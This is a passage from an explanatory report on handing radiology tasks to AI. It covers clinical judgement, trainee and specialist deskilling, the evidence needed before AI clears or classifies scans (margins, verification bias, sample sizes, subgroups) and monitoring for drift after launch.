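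When a single radiologist reads an X-ray, the safest of these options is probably for them to read it unaided first and then see the AI's result. Planted cases can be used to test whether this works. Confirming the AI's result this way saves little or no time. Two readers in the aneurysm study also said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, for fear of legal consequences, and changing the order of reading would not remove that pressure.

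## Clinical judgement that stays with the radiologist

Even when a label is correct and confirmed, most of the clinical decisions still have to be made. The radiologist has to answer the referring doctor's question, compare the scan with earlier ones, decide whether an unexpected finding matters and recommend any further test. If the scan shows a collapsed lung, someone has to phone the ward. Radiologists also present scans at cancer meetings, and many do biopsies guided by ultrasound or CT.

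### One nodule, four sets of advice

Suppose an AI marks an 8 mm solid lung nodule as suspicious on a CT scan, and the radiologist agrees. In the earlier invented example, 45 of the 235 nodules with that label (19%) were malignant. The table, whose percentages are also invented, shows how one more fact about the patient could change both the risk and the advice.

| What else the radiologist knows | Chance of cancer | Reasonable advice |
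|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | Another CT within months, or further tests now |
| A CT from three years ago shows the same nodule, unchanged | 0.8% | Usually no more scans |
| The nodule is new, and the patient has had kidney cancer | 66% | Prompt discussion at a cancer meeting, probably a biopsy |
| The patient has had a fever and cough for a week | 6% | Treat the infection, then repeat the CT some weeks later |

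The second row assumes that 2% of the malignant nodules and 60% of the benign ones would have looked the same three years earlier, which leaves about one malignant nodule and 114 benign ones. The third assumes that 30% of new nodules in such patients, rather than 5%, are malignant before the AI labels any of them. The last assumes that 10% of patients with malignant nodules and 40% of those with benign ones would have a fever and cough.

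Comparison with the old CT brings the risk below the 3% follow-up cut-off used earlier. But the radiologist has to choose the right scan for comparison, because a slow-growing cancer can look unchanged after six months. Part-solid nodules need more caution, since some are cancers that barely change for years.

For the patient who has had kidney cancer, calling the finding "suspicious" is correct but of little use. Her doctors need to know whether the kidney cancer has spread or she has a new lung cancer, because the treatments differ. Fever makes cancer less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a tumour that blocks an airway can cause pneumonia. A report that attributes the finding to infection and doesn't recommend a repeat CT could delay a cancer diagnosis by months.

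The wording of a report matters to patients too. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in which patients saw 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan did. A patient whose nodule has not changed in three years could read the word "suspicious" before anyone explains it.

When AI finds more nodules, radiologists face more of these decisions. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) describes a randomised trial in people without symptoms who had arranged their own health checks. The nodule detection rate was 52.9% with AI and 32.6% without it, and radiologists using AI recommended more follow-up scans. Reading time hardly differed, and doctors diagnosed no lung cancers in either group during the reported follow-up. AuntMinnie, apparently describing the same trial, gives group sizes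 of 447 and 464. The burdens of extra follow-up begin immediately, but these groups are too small to show whether it would eventually save lives.

### What AI could do with the patient's records

An AI with access to the patient's records might find the old CT, the kidney cancer and the fever by itself. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main US professional body for radiologists, described a similar system, which it called hypothetical, in a February 2026 letter to the US health department. In the ACR's example, a radiologist finds an unclear liver lesion, and an AI reviews earlier scans, pathology, clinical notes and blood tests, then proposes diagnoses with a likelihood for each.

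The split below is a judgement about which parts of the remaining work such a system could plausibly take over.

| Task | What AI could do with full records | What would still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the referrer | Draft an answer to the stated question | Recognising that the doctor has asked the wrong question |
| Comparing earlier scans | Find them, match the nodule and measure growth | Resolving doubtful matches and measurements |
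| Judging incidental findings | Apply a published guideline | Deciding when age or other illness makes follow-up pointless |
| Choosing the next test | Suggest one | Weighing it against the patient's wishes and local waiting times |
| Calling urgent results | Send an alert and track whether anyone opens it | Making sure a doctor has understood and will act |
| Case conferences | Assemble the scans and history | Reconsidering the diagnosis when a surgeon or pathologist disagrees |
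| Biopsies | Help to plan the needle's path | Doing the procedure and dealing with complications |

There is fairly good evidence that context helps radiologists. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, having the clinical history made radiologists more accurate. Radiologists reviewing AI false alarms on mammograms also dismissed far more of them when they had an earlier mammogram to compare.

The evidence on AI is more indirect. In Moscow, the history or earlier scans might have prevented about two-thirds of the significant misses, but that does not show a program would have used the information correctly. The Chinese trial of AI drafts did not test this, because it excluded patients with earlier chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnie, Rajpurkar and Topol think AI must get substantially better at managing context before departments can widely use it to prepare a patient's history.

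Giving a model more text could also hide a failure to use the image. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* describes a Stanford study, not yet peer reviewed, in which AI models scored well on chest X-ray benchmarks and wrote detailed explanations of findings without receiving any X-rays. If the records mention kidney cancer and a cough, a model could report "suspicious nodule" from the text alone and often be right. A department could check for this offline by keeping a patient's records the same and swapping in another patient's scan. If the draft barely changes, the model is relying on the records.

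### Assistant, separate roles or wider autonomy

The ACR wants AI to assist what it calls a "qualified end-user", someone who could do the same work without AI. In a 2026 column, the chair of the ACR's board calls radiologists' distinctive contribution the "human margin", which consists of clinical judgement, managing uncertainty, taking responsibility for the recommendation, and communicating with doctors and patients. AI would take over clerical and low-value tasks and gather the relevant information. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, took a similar position in November 2026. *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (Southwick, 2026) reports him as saying that AI would not be a substitute for doctors but that they would have to accept using it.

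This is the most cautious arrangement, but it does little to relieve the shortage of readers. The ACR acknowledges in its letter that AI often increases radiologists' work in the short term. It also represents the people whose jobs are at stake.

Rajpurkar and Topol regard AI assistance as part of the problem. Radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", Rajpurkar told RSNA. He and Topol therefore want to give AI and radiologists separate tasks or cases. Their editorial, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, presents this role separation as a way to avoid both automation bias and its opposite, automation neglect. Yu and colleagues found that AI help made some radiologists perform worse, which supports the pair's concern, but not independently, because Rajpurkar co-authored that study.

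*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* offers another argument for separation. People often make perceptual errors or lose concentration, while AI tends to fail on unfamiliar cases or when it lacks context. Each could make up for the other's weaknesses, but if AI handles a whole case alone, the benefit depends on knowing in advance whether it or the radiologist will do better on that scan.

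Dividing the tasks within one case carries a different risk. Suppose AI prepares the history of the patient with the new nodule and leaves out her kidney cancer. The scan would not reveal the omission, so the radiologist could read the CT correctly and still recommend another in three months, which would be sensible if she had no history of cancer.

Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also propose clinical certification for AI, perhaps by independent bodies. Rajpurkar expects the bigger change when AI can competently handle the range of tasks a senior trainee does, and says it cannot do so yet.

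Some hospital leaders want to move faster. Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, a public network of 11 hospitals, told a New York panel on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. He proposed that AI read images first and radiologists check the abnormal ones, which he said would bring "major savings". According to Infobae's *Cáncer de mama* (2026), Sandra Scott of One Brooklyn Health said this could transform hospitals that have little money.

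Katz's proposal is less radical than the word "replace" suggests, since Rajpurkar and Topol's case-allocation model also allows AI to clear normal scans and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. The main differences are that Katz emphasised cost and thought the technology was ready.

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center network, gave the panel's main statistic. *Le PDG du plus grand réseau hospitalier public des USA* reports his claim that, for women not at high risk, a negative AI result is wrong in about 3 cases in 10,000. That is about a sixth of the interval cancer rate after double reading in MASAI, which suggests he counted fewer kinds of missed cancer or followed women for less time. He also said the AI was better than humans, a claim that Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes to Katz. The 3 in 10,000 figure cannot support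 that claim without the radiologists' error rate for the same women.

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Some harm is likely, though radiologists miss disease too. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* reports strong patient opposition to AI interpreting scans without a radiologist's oversight.

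Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, disputes the savings. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he says radiology labour costs less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million, while the system expects a structural deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. This is a strong argument against using AI to fix a hospital's finances, but it doesn't rebut Scott's argument about access, because a hospital that can't recruit radiologists may need readers more than it needs to save money.

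The effect on the profession is just as disputed. Beger and colleagues each wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035. Korchi expects demand for imaging to grow faster than output per radiologist, so the profession expands. Beger expects fewer radiologists with a harder job, because AI will handle the routine scans and leave them the rare, ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Agten expects three tiers, with a small elite handling complex cases and overseeing the AI, a second group doing ultrasound and procedures, and a large remote workforce checking AI output for little more than a trainee's pay.

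All three writers expect a licensed radiologist to remain accountable. These are opinions, and two of the writers have commercial interests. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging AI, and Korchi owns shares in several companies in the field. Agten, who wrote the bleakest forecast, declares no conflicts. In the UK, which is already short of radiologists, departments could use a lot of saved time before they needed fewer of them, but a health system cutting its budget might cut posts instead.

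### Trainees who see few normal scans

Checking AI output gives a radiologist less practice than reading a scan from scratch. Beger and colleagues describe three risks for trainees: never learning a skill, losing one they had, and learning to repeat the AI's mistakes. They consider it unresolved whether any of these will happen across specialty training.

The first risk comes mainly from clearing. Trainees have to learn how much normal anatomy varies before they can recognise what is abnormal. If AI cleared 60% of mammograms, as in the earlier example, many of the normal ones left would look unusual enough that the AI could not confidently call them normal. A trainee who read only the remaining mammograms could get a distorted idea of both normal breasts and how often cancer occurs. A department following the ACR's rule could then find that its new radiologists were not "qualified end-users",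 because they had never learned to do the work without AI.

An experiment in another field shows that AI can interfere with learning. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Trainees who start from AI drafts may also learn less. The trial is less relevant to clearing, where trainees never see the normal scans and so don't read them with AI help.

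The lost practice should be fairly easy to replace, because cleared scans stay in the archive. A department could give trainees a random selection to read without AI, mixed with scans of proven disease. At a minute each, 100 mammograms would take less than two hours. This reading would use some of the time AI saves, so hospitals would need to set aside teaching hours before calculating the savings.

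### Specialists who lose practice

The best-known evidence that experienced doctors can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. After it was introduced, the doctors had it on some days and not on others.

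In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused all of it. Detection on the days with AI was also lower than before, at 25.3%. AI usually raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed too.

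One known change is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the roughly three months before AI was introduced and 1,382 in the roughly three months after. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera. The Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou also warns in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the statistical adjustment could not correct for.

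Budzyń and colleagues interpret the lower rate on AI days differently. They suggest that the doctors' unaided performance had declined, and that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had weakened. That is possible, but a change in patients could also explain these data. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed almost the same, so any additional growths missed were probably mostly less dangerous ones.

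A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline. One centre put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed detection from 2021 to 2023, with 4,712 matched patients in the analysis. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and the performance of the others did not change significantly. This study was also observational. It excluded examinations by novices, so it does not show that trainees would avoid a decline.

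These results transfer only partly to radiology. An endoscopist must steer the camera and expose the bowel wall while looking for polyps, whereas a radiologist can go back over a complete set of images. In these studies, AI marked findings while the doctor carried out the examination. This is closer to a radiologist reading scans that AI has marked than to AI clearing normal scans without a radiologist reading them. In the second case, radiologists lose practice because they never see the scans that AI clears.

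The closest evidence from radiology also concerns marked scans. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, three senior radiologists used AI to find lung nodules for about 26 months, then reread 980 chest CTs they had reported before they started using it.

| When the radiologists read the scans, all without AI | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original reports, before using AI | 37.8% |
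| On stopping AI after 26 months | 26.5% |
| After three months without AI | 43.2% |

The first fall may have come as much from losing the patient's history as from losing the AI, because the original readings were ordinary clinical reports and the rereadings used the images alone. The missing history is less able to explain the later rise, since both rereadings used only images. The radiologists may have recovered the habit of searching for small nodules, or seeing the same scans again may have helped them. A comparison group that had never used AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

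The study also had no reference standard, so some of the extra nodules may have been false positives, and most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less. Still, a recovery within three months looks more like a lapsed habit than a lost skill. That would be reassuring for radiologists who return to unaided reading gradually, but much less so if the AI fails suddenly, when a department needs spare reading capacity and its radiologists may be at their least careful.

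## Evidence needed before each handover

Reading capacity is slow to rebuild, so a department needs most of its evidence before it hands over a task. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) calls the possible effect on staffing "irrevocable" and advises the NHS to establish that a system keeps working before releasing staff for other tasks. The guidance has since been replaced by an evidence review and a position statement from the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which recommends changes to screening programmes. It is still useful because it matches different uses of AI to the kinds of study they need.

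In the table, (G) marks entries taken from that guidance, which covered only breast screening. Unmarked entries are proposals that apply similar reasoning to the other steps.

| Step | Question | Study design | Main outcome | Comparison | Result that should stop the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Is the AI accurate enough to try on live scans? | Retrospective test on unselected scans, with the software fixed beforehand (G) | Sensitivity and specificity, counting interval cancers (G) | Double reading with arbitration (G); for X-rays, routine reports plus expert rereading | The lower confidence limit for either measure is unacceptable (G) |
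| Worklist ordering | Do urgent patients get results sooner without dangerous delays for others? | Shadow mode, then staged rollout | Time to report for all urgent patients, flagged or not | The existing reading order | Unflagged urgent patients wait longer than a limit set in advance |
| Fewer human readers | Does the programme still find the dangerous cancers? | Randomised trial (G) | Interval cancers and recalls (G) | Double reading with arbitration (G) | The confidence interval for either outcome extends beyond its margin |
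| Clearing | How much serious disease goes unread, and what happens to those patients? | Paired trial, then randomised trial (G for the second) | Serious disease found later in people whose scans AI cleared | Radiologists read every scan, with the same AI support | The upper confidence limit for missed disease exceeds the margin |
| Preliminary classification with confirmation | Do radiologists write better reports with the AI's label? | Randomised comparison in live reading (G) | Serious errors in the final report, counted by finding | Radiologists reading without AI | Serious errors increase for any important finding |

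In a trial of clearing, radiologists in both groups should have the same AI support, unlike in AITIC. Otherwise, the benefit of that support could hide the cancers missed because of clearing.

The evidence needed under the guidance also depends on whether AI finds the same mix of disease as radiologists do. If it does, evidence of accuracy may be enough. If it finds many more low-grade in-situ cancers, for example, the programme also needs interval cancer rates or longer follow-up, because a rise in detection could be mostly overdiagnosis.

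### What each study design can show

A retrospective test runs the AI on stored scans from patients whose outcomes are known. It is cheap and lets a department compare several products on the same patients, but it does not show how radiologists would respond to the AI's output. The results also depend on the threshold applied to the AI's scores. In three of the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the researchers had not fixed this threshold in advance, so they could have chosen one that suited their data.

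Researchers can add radiologists to a study by asking them to read a test set, but they read differently when no patient depends on the answer. Taylor-Phillips, Seedat and colleagues (2022) call this the laboratory effect in *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence*, and conclude that the UK NSC needs prospective studies of any AI system before it enters the screening pathway.

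Shadow mode shows whether the software works with a hospital's current scanners and patients. It can reveal a bad threshold within weeks, long before anyone knows which patients had cancer. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography AI this way at two services, they wanted it to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first human reader. They reviewed the figures after about two weeks and raised the threshold, but only one service then met the target.

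Shadow mode is much less informative about missed cancers. Kelly and colleagues' run included only 73 screen-detected cancers. Even if the AI had flagged all of them, its true sensitivity could have been as low as 96%.

A paired trial uses both ways of reading on the same people's scans. Differences between patients can't distort the comparison, so it needs fewer participants than a randomised trial. It is also safer, but because radiologists still read every scan, as in AITIC, it can't show how patients would fare without them.

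Only a randomised trial directly compares people whose care depended on the new arrangement with similar people whose care did not. It needs many participants and long follow-up, though researchers can check for harm along the way. MASAI's planned safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women, and *Augmentation or erosion?* gives detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052), but it was good evidence that detection hadn't fallen. The interval cancer results came much later.

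A staged rollout introduces AI at a few sites before the rest. It tests practical matters such as computer failures, incident plans and staff redeployment. Under the interim guidance, a pilot checks that a product works as described, and evidence of its accuracy should already exist. A rollout can provide some evidence of effectiveness if the sites start in random order, because sites still waiting for AI show what would have happened without it. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a change in patients or staffing can look like an effect of the AI.

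### Choosing an acceptable loss

A non-inferiority trial asks whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin, $\Delta$, that the researchers set in advance. If $d$ is the additional harm under the new method, it passes when

$$\text{upper confidence limit of } d<\Delta$$

A margin can be hard to judge as a percentage. The table converts three margins, including MASAI's 20% margin for interval cancers, into numbers for 100,000 women, 700 of whom have cancer that screening could detect.

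| Margin | What it allows per 100,000 women |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity 5 percentage points lower | 35 more missed cancers |
| Specificity 5 percentage points lower | About 5,000 more false alarms |
| 20% more interval cancers, starting from 1.76 per 1,000 | 35 more interval cancers |

Kelly and colleagues used the 5-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity. Their trial management group agreed on it beforehand, and they describe it as stringent compared with the margins in earlier breast-screening studies. But a 5-point drop in specificity means about 5,000 extra false alarms per 100,000 women, which would more than double the recalls in a programme that recalls 4% of women, unless arbitration removed them. Warren and colleagues, who also used 5 points for both, suggest that future studies consider separate margins.

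A loose margin for specificity could defeat the purpose of using AI. The UK NSC (2023) notes that tests after a recall, which can include ultrasound and biopsy, need far more staff than reading the mammograms does. NHS guidance for developers says the committee considers unnecessary referrals and workload as well as technical accuracy.

A better way to choose a margin is to decide how many additional late diagnoses per 100,000 people the saved time would justify, given how the department would use that time. Researchers have a reason to prefer a wide margin because it allows a smaller trial. If the two methods are equally good, reducing MASAI's margin from 20% to 10% would require nearly four times as many women.

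The people who choose the margin usually don't bear its risk. A woman whose cancer is missed may need harsher treatment or die, while the department and its other patients benefit from the time saved. Patients should help set the margin. Two members of a patient group sat on the steering committee for Kelly and colleagues' study, which is a reasonable model if such members can influence the margin.

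Small permitted losses can accumulate across handovers. Suppose a programme makes three handovers and compares each one only with the arrangement before it. If each increases interval cancers by 20%, the rate rises from 1.76 to about 3.0 per 1,000, although every step was within its margin. Programmes should therefore compare later handovers with the original standard of care as well.

### Missed disease that nobody looks for

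Verification bias arises when a test result determines who gets the further checks that would show whether the test was right. For example, a woman with a suspicious mammogram may have a biopsy, while a woman goes home without one if AI clears her mammogram.

In the earlier invented example, AI cleared 60,000 of 100,000 mammograms, including 21 of the 700 with cancer. Radiologists who read the other 40,000 might find 591 cancers. If nobody follows up the cleared women, the records will contain only those 591 cancers, all of which the AI flagged, so its measured sensitivity will be 100%. It would still be 100% if the AI had cleared 210 mammograms with cancer instead of 21.

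In Kelly and colleagues' retrospective study, the AI's sensitivity depended heavily on which cancers were counted. It was 91% for cancers found at the same screening round, but 54% when the count also included interval cancers and those found at the next round, over 39 months of follow-up. Some of the cancers the AI didn't detect probably became visible only later. The first human reader's sensitivity on the longer count was 44%.

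The bias can also make AI look worse than it is. If the AI flags a cancer that both radiologists miss, a study without follow-up will count that as a false alarm. Only seven of the 13 studies in Sossavi and colleagues' review linked negative screens to a cancer registry.

Follow-up also has weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues generally required a later negative screen to be confident that a woman did not have cancer. They acknowledge that this may have excluded some underserved women who could not attend screening regularly.

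The other remedy is to have radiologists read a sample of the cleared scans. This gives an answer within days, but it finds only what the radiologists can see. It works best if the scans are mixed into an ordinary worklist, so that readers don't know the AI called them normal. For chest X-rays, which have no equivalent of interval cancers, a department could combine such a sample with records of later CT scans, hospital admissions and cancer registrations.

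A small sample is weak evidence. If radiologists read 3,000 of the 60,000 cleared mammograms and found no cancer, the rest could still contain up to about one cancer per 1,000, which would be nearly 60 cancers, or 8% of the total. A department can learn more from the same number of readings by sampling more heavily near the threshold, where missed cancers are most likely. If it reads half of those scans and one in 20 of the others, each cancer found in the first group counts as two in the estimate, and each one in the second group counts as 20.

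### How many scans are enough

A study that finds no misses has not shown that misses never happen. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest miss rate reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, an AI that misses none of 300 cancers probably has a miss rate of no more than 3 in 300, or 1%, and so a sensitivity of at least 99%. At 7 cancers per 1,000 women, finding 300 takes about 43,000 screens.

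One miss raises the requirement considerably.

| Cancers missed | Cancers needed to support 99% sensitivity | Screens at 7 cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 43,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 68,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 90,000 |
| 3 | 775 | 111,000 |

A good program would usually fail a study planned around the first row, because an AI with a true sensitivity of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 cancers. To give that AI about an 80% chance of demonstrating a sensitivity of at least 99%, the study would need roughly 1,950 cancers from 280,000 screens and could allow up to 12 misses.

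By the same rule, finding no missed cancers among 30,000 cleared scans with complete follow-up bounds the miss rate at about 1 in 10,000. In the example with 60,000 cleared scans, that means at most six missed cancers out of 700, so this test is about as strict as the one with 300 cancers.

Current software would probably fail a test that allowed no cancers among 30,000 mammograms tagged normal. Radiologists in PRAIM found about one cancer in every 5,800 mammograms tagged normal, so 30,000 would contain about five, and the chance of finding none would be under 1%. A programme could reasonably accept a higher rate, but it should say so before seeing the results.

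The evidence for letting AI clear scans also needs a definition of a miss. At the rate in MASAI's ordinary double-reading group, 30,000 women would develop about 53 interval cancers in two years, and nobody would expect AI to prevent all of them. The important misses are the cancers a radiologist would have acted on. Reviewers can estimate how many there were by rereading the scans of women who developed interval cancers, mixed with normal scans, without knowing which are which.

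By these standards, many published studies are small. Sossavi and colleagues accepted retrospective studies with at least 10,000 screens, partly because a study of that size would estimate the cancer detection rate to within about 1.4 per 1,000. That margin of error is as large as the entire gain in detection in MASAI, so such a study could reveal a disastrous drop in detection but not a modest one.

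### Rare findings and subgroups

Rare findings require much larger studies. In the shadow test at Northwestern, only 33 of 97,651 X-rays showed an urgent, unexpected pneumothorax. At that rate, a study would need nearly 900,000 consecutive X-rays to include 300 such cases. No single department can collect that many cases of every dangerous finding, so hospitals would have to pool theirs.

Subgroups cause the same difficulty. The next table uses the ethnic mix in Warren and colleagues' study of two London centres and assumes 7 cancers per 1,000 women in every group.

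| Group | Share of women | Total screens needed for 300 cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | About 310,000 |
| Black | 9.0% | About 480,000 |
| Mixed ethnicity | 2.4% | About 1.8 million |

Kelly and colleagues set a lower threshold. They estimate that 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup would be enough to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, and that this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The number of examinations looks too low, because at their own detection rate of about 8 per 1,000, finding that many cancers would take 19,000 to 25,000. Their mixed-ethnicity group had 21 cancers on the longer count, so even if the AI had detected all of them, its true miss rate could have been as high as about 14%.

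To measure the sensitivity of AI alone, researchers can collect extra cancer cases from archives instead of waiting for them to appear in a representative sample. Warren and colleagues recommend using such enriched sets alongside representative ones. Enrichment is less of a problem for software than for human readers, because a fixed program's output for one case doesn't depend on how many of the others contain cancer. The added cancers still have to resemble those found in ordinary screening.

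Accuracy results need to be broken down by scanner model, because grouping them by manufacturer can hide differences. Kelly and colleagues found similar accuracy across three manufacturers, but the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. They also calculated breast density only for Hologic machines, which supplied 71% of the mammograms, so their results on dense breasts may not apply to other manufacturers' machines.

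Warren and colleagues found that sensitivity on Siemens mammograms was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with two human readers. The group included only 35 cancers, so the gap amounts to two women. This small difference is still a concern because only 0.9% of the AI's training images came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. A department that uses Siemens machines should run a larger test before relying on the overall result.

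A bad result in one subgroup shouldn't automatically stop a handover, because some bad results will occur by chance. If a study tests 29 subgroups and each has a 5% chance of a false warning, one or two warnings are likely even if the AI works equally well for everyone. But a small subgroup can also have too few cases to reveal a real problem. A department could exclude a group from clearing until there is enough data on it, although that group would then miss any benefit of faster reading.

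### Why evidence does not carry over between steps

A program can be excellent at clearing scans but poor at classifying them. Suppose it flags 99 of 100 abnormal chest X-rays for a radiologist but gives the right diagnosis for only 60 of them. Its sensitivity in a clearing study would be 99%, because any flag, even for the wrong disease, keeps the scan from being cleared.

The location of the AI's mark matters in the same way. Warren and colleagues' AI flagged 27% of the women who later developed interval cancers, but it marked the site of the cancer in only 16%. If the AI is used only to clear mammograms, flagging the other women still counts as a success, because a radiologist would read their mammograms. But a radiologist who followed the mark would look in the wrong place. Vasilev and colleagues consider AI ready to clear chest X-rays, but they describe testing its ability to classify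 disease as a separate next step.

Evidence for letting AI clear films in one population may not apply to another. Using their pooled sensitivity of 97.8%, Vasilev and colleagues estimate that AI would miss 99 abnormal films per 10,000 where 45% of films are abnormal, and 187 where 85% are. They assume that sensitivity stays the same as patients become sicker, and the confidence interval for the first figure is 40 to 234.

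The accuracy of AI alone also poorly predicts how it performs when a radiologist has to confirm its findings. In Warren and colleagues' study, one reader plus AI had a sensitivity nearly 10 percentage points higher than two human readers before arbitration, but only about one point higher after it. A department that approved the AI based on its results before arbitration would have expected many more early diagnoses than it got.

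Simulating the human decision is not a reliable substitute for observing it. Sossavi and colleagues cite research in which simulated arbitration underestimated the effects on both cancer detection and recalls. Readers may also respond to the AI differently as they gain experience with it. At the end of Warren and colleagues' study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI. A year of good results might make them accept more of its correct flags and more of its errors.

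Pooling trials doesn't solve the problem if they tested different handovers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, a Korean study of AI support for a single reader. None of the three tested clearing. The pooled detection rate was 13% higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% lower to 55% higher. The reviewers advise against using that figure because the trials addressed different questions.

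### The cost of waiting

The strongest objection to these requirements is that delays in reading scans also harm patients. In Kelly and colleagues' shadow test, the AI finished reading a typical mammogram 18 minutes after it was taken, while the first human reading came after two days. A two-day delay rarely matters in screening, but one of several weeks can matter for someone with lung cancer.

Evidence can also be out of date by the time it arrives. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* summarised the interval cancer results in February 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of its software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with 2.1. Repeating a five-year trial for every upgrade would be impractical. The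 interim guidance would sometimes accept a direct comparison of the old and new systems on the same women instead, provided the new system finds a similar mix of disease and radiologists are likely to respond to it in the same way.

Demanding complete proof before any use would be circular, because some of the evidence can only come from use. Schiaffino and colleagues describe four phases of evidence set out by the World Health Organization, the last of which requires continuous monitoring of AI in use. They reserve strong recommendations for products that reach that phase. For mammography screening, they support careful adoption with monitoring in the meantime.

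Whether delays justify letting AI clear X-rays depends on the backlog. Suppose 10,000 chest X-rays are waiting, 100 of them show serious disease, and radiologists need six weeks to read them all. The average wait is three weeks. If AI clears half the X-rays and leaves 98 of the 100 serious cases for radiologists, the average wait for those 98 patients falls to a week and a half, saving them 147 weeks in total. The other two patients might wait a year for a diagnosis, losing 98 weeks between them.

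Clearing scans results in less total delay, but a year's delay for one patient can be far worse than ten days' delay for dozens. Reordering the worklist would work better. If radiologists read the flagged films first and the rest afterwards, the 98 patients whose films were flagged still gain 147 weeks in total, while the other two lose only about three weeks between them. A temporary backlog is therefore a reason to reorder the worklist rather than to clear scans.

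The case for clearing is much stronger when the shortage is permanent. If radiologists never reach the low-scoring films, an AI report may be better than none. Clearing could also be justified if radiologists would find more serious disease by spending the three weeks on another queue, such as overdue CT scans, than on the low-scoring films.

A department without time to read all of its low-scoring films can still collect evidence. If it can read only half, it could choose that half at random, let AI clear the rest, and follow both groups of patients. The department would still read as many films as it could, and the comparison would show how much disease radiologists find in films that the AI would have cleared.

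## Monitoring after handover and returning work to radiologists

A study done before handover tests the AI with the scanners, patients and software of that time. The AI's performance can change, or drift, if any of these change later or if radiologists start working differently. A department needs a way to detect drift, and radiologists to read the scans if it has to stop using the AI.

### What changes after launch

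Radiologists can miss a change in a mammography machine that affects an AI's readings. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a Scottish study in which a software upgrade to the machines roughly tripled the share of women an AI flagged for recall, from 8–13% a month to 24–39%. The AI had not changed, but the upgrade had altered the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see. The first human readers' recall rate stayed about the same.

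That study was retrospective, so the extra flags affected nobody. In a programme where AI clears scans, a similar jump would send more mammograms back to radiologists, which adds work but is fairly safe. A new machine that lowers the scores is more dangerous, because the AI clears more scans and the programme seems to be doing well as the workload falls.

Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 UK mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. Each of the seven models had between two and seven software versions in use. Siemens machines used X-ray doses from 80% to 150% of the standard, and dose affects how grainy the image is. All five centres with Fujifilm machines had different image-processing settings. Manufacturers' notes on a new version are not always complete, and a department sometimes cannot reverse an update. The audit did not run AI on the images, so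 it doesn't show how many of these differences matter for AI reading.

Some AI systems need a separate threshold for each type of mammography device. In the retrospective study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, giving each of three devices its own threshold reduced the number of AI-flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Even then, the AI would have at least doubled the number of cases going to consensus meetings.

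Patients and radiologists change too. Kelly and colleagues found that human readers' specificity had increased between 2016 and the London shadow test, so the human benchmark for the AI had changed.

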